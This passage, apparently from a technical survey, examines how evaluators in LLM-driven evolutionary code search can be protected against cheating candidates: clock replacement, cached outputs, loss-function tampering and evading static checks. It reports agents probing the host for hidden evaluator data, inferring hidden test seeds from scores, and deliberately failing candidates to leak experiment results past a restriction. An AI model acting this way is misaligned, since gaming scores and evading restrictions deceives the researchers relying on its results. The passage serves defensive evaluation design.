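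Suppose a kernel needs 5 milliseconds and moves its work to a second GPU stream. A timer that measures only the main stream might record 0.02 milliseconds. The outside process still records the full 5 milliseconds because it waits for text that depends on the kernel's result. If the program outputs the text before the result is ready, the text is likely to be wrong. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to check the source code for extra streams or ban them.

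The same arrangement deals with three other cheats:

- **Replacing the clock.** The clock that counts is in another process.
- **Returning a stored output.** The model calls the kernel thousands of times with changing inputs, so an old result soon corrupts the text.
- **Lowering the precision.** Small rounding errors can build up over many layers and make the answers less accurate. If accuracy doesn't fall, the kernel has arguably done nothing wrong. This avoids the problem of deciding which number conversions to forbid.

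*RealisticTritonBench* argues for these protections but doesn't test them on kernels written to cheat. Its accuracy and speed tests are separate runs, so a kernel that could detect the speed test, perhaps from the size of the requests, could skip work there and behave properly in the accuracy test. Patches in SWE-fficiency exploited the same gap between testing and timing. Checking the text produced during the timed run would close it. *RealisticTritonBench* also doesn't say whether the timing process has its own user account. Without one, the kernel's code might be able to edit the timing program's files.

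Timing the whole program also makes the score less sensitive. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the running time and starts taking 1.4 times as long, the whole program takes only 2% longer. The slower kernel would still pass, because the benchmark accepts anything at least 0.98 times as fast as the human-written version. An evolutionary search needs to detect small improvements, so it would probably need a quick isolated test as well.

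The full test finds problems that isolated tests miss. On average, the five models' kernels passed all the unit tests on 43% of tasks, but only 19% of tasks had kernels that met the accuracy and speed requirements as well. One kernel added numbers in a different order and rounded them differently. The errors were too small to fail a unit test, but they accumulated and lowered the model's score on mathematics questions. This was a mistake rather than a cheat, and a ban on language features would not have caught it either.

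### Overwriting the settings that decide the score

An evaluator can also let a candidate change a protected setting and then change it back. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, used a modified OpenEvolve to search for faster ways to train a small language model. A program had to reach a loss of 3.28, where loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The candidate could edit any part of the training code, but the evaluator overwrote several settings when the program ran:

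- **The training and validation data.** Otherwise a candidate could test itself on easier text.
- **The length of the validation passages.** With more preceding text to go on, a model can predict the next word better without being a better model.
- **The loss function.** A function that halved every result would report 3.28 when the true loss was 6.56, which a model reaches much earlier in training.

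The evaluator also prevents changes to the masks that control which words the model can use. Without these masks, the model could look at the word it was supposed to predict.

A static check would have to recognise every way of changing these settings, and would reject an otherwise good program for a harmless edit. Overwriting the settings cancels the edit, so the rest of the program can still compete. But it also rules out some real discoveries. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a search can't find a better way to calculate the loss, and suggest that a future version could check whether a new function is equivalent to the original. Alternatively, candidates could train with any loss function, and trusted code could then measure the finished model with the standard one.

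If the candidate's code runs in the same process after the settings are overwritten, it may be able to change them again. The paper doesn't describe a barrier against this or report how many programs tried to cheat.

The search tested about 900 programs and reduced the training time from 175.2 seconds, the record at the time, to 172.7. Its main improvement was storing some large matrices as 16-bit numbers. Unlike the lowered precision in *SOL-ExecBench*, this was a legitimate discovery, because the program still had to reach the same loss.

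### AgenticEvolve: rules without a barrier

Peng and colleagues relied mainly on instructions. In their system, language model agents write candidate programs and run their own experiments between evaluations. Agents are prompted not to touch files outside a temporary directory, which doesn't contain the evaluator or its hidden data. But their code runs as ordinary processes on the host, with no operating-system sandbox. Peng and colleagues later checked compliance by searching the recorded code, output and reasoning for suspicious activity and reviewing each match by hand.

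They concede that enforcing limits on file access would require such a sandbox. Their own audits support this. In an early run on an equation-finding problem, an error message revealed where the evaluator was stored, and a later candidate used that path to find the training data. The researchers discarded the affected set of runs, shortened the error messages and added a static check before repeating them. The check rejects candidates that:

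- import anything except NumPy and Python's `math` module
- call functions that open files or execute code
- use names with double underscores.

The paper doesn't say whether the check covers NumPy's own file functions. The check applies only to candidates, while the agents' experiment scripts still run freely. The other methods' equation runs had already finished, and the researchers didn't repeat them with the new check.

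In the reported runs, the audits found several attempts to reach hidden data, but none succeeded. One agent saw the evaluator's location in an error message, searched the host's home and temporary directories for its source code, and tried to import it. The test data and correct equations were on the same machine, in a directory the agent didn't find. On the packing and scheduling tasks, 120 of 131 failed evaluations revealed the evaluator's location, and no agent used it. These results suggest that most agents followed the rules most of the time, but that isn't reliable enough for a search that runs thousands of programs.

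In the equation task, part of the design gave stronger protection than the instructions did. The evaluator calls each candidate with symbols instead of numbers, gets back a formula and fits it to the data itself. Fourteen candidates tried to print or otherwise return values from the evaluation, but they got nothing useful because they had never received the data.

### What isolation cannot detect

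Running a candidate in a virtual machine does not stop it from passing a weak test with a wrong answer, as when a sorting program returns an empty list. The scoring formula in the language-model training search may have had a similar weakness. It multiplied the average time per training step by the final loss, and lower scores were better. A program that trains the model properly, taking 0.1 seconds per step and reaching a loss of 3.28, would score 0.328. A program that leaves the model untrained would have a loss of about 10.8, the result of guessing evenly among 50,000 possible tokens. If its steps took 0.01 seconds, it would get a better score of 0.108. Unless the search separately excluded programs that missed the 3.28 target, it could have built on such a program without any breach of the sandbox.

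A sandbox doesn't stop a candidate from containing a copy of someone else's library, or stored answers, as General Reasoning's lookup-table compiler did. Hiding the answer files doesn't help if the language model learned the answers in training. If a candidate hands its work to a permitted library, that can't be seen from outside the process, though PassNet could detect it by intercepting operations.

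The scores a candidate is allowed to see can reveal something about hidden data. In AgenticEvolve's packing task, the agents knew how the evaluator generated its test cases and a standard method's score on them. In three analyses, on the packing and scheduling tasks, agents tried to work back from the returned scores to the hidden cases, for example by generating cases from one random seed after another and looking for a match. One agent claimed to have found the right seed, but only 1.1% of the values it produced matched the hidden ones. With 81 possible values, chance alone would give about 1.2%.

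Such a search might succeed if the evaluator used a common seed like 42, and no sandbox would prevent it. Using a long, secret random seed would prevent it, and rounding the scores would also help, because many seeds would then give the same score.

Error messages can leak information in the same way. In two of AgenticEvolve's comparison runs, agents that weren't allowed to do experiments got around the restriction by making candidates fail on purpose. One candidate simulated about 150 packing rules while loading and returned their rankings in an error message. A sandbox wouldn't have stopped this, because the evaluator passed the message on.

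### One candidate in three set-ups

The earlier sorting candidate hands its work to the operating system's sort utility, whose processor time the evaluator doesn't count. A variant of it sorts the list itself, correctly but slowly, if the utility won't start.

The static check uses AST-GUARD's list, which includes Python's `subprocess` module. The sandbox runs the candidate in a separate process under a restricted account, with a filter that blocks it from starting other programs. The last column of the table covers a later version of the candidate, which starts the same utility through a library that isn't on the list.

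| Set-up | Original candidate | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Static check only | The check rejects it before it runs | The utility sorts the list, and the candidate gets a false high score |
| Sandbox only | The call fails, and the candidate gets an honest low score | The call fails, and the candidate gets an honest low score |
| Both | The check rejects it before it runs | The call fails, and the candidate gets an honest low score |

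If the static check is the only defence, it rejects the original version within a few milliseconds, and the search builds nothing from it. The later version passes the check and nothing else stops it, so it ranks first and the search starts building on it.

With only the sandbox, neither version gains anything by trying to start the utility. But both remain in the database with the call in their code, and a descendant could win the search through a better sorting routine and still contain the call. When someone runs that program outside the sandbox, the call will work. The program will unexpectedly start another process, and its speed will no longer come from the code that the search tested.

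When a system uses both a static check and a sandbox, the check rejects candidates that use forbidden features openly. It does this with little computation and keeps their code out of later candidates. The sandbox blocks disguised uses at run time and can record the attempts. The evaluator can then reject those candidates too, and the designer can add the new methods to the static check's list.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit of using both the static check and the sandbox. Suppose 1% of 1,000 candidates try to start a process, the static check misses 10% of them and the sandbox fails to stop 1%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% with the check alone, 10% with the sandbox alone and 1% with both. This assumes that the two fail independently, which is plausible here because an unlisted library and a faulty system-call filter are largely unrelated.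 The assumption doesn't hold for the candidate that returns an empty list, which passes both every time.
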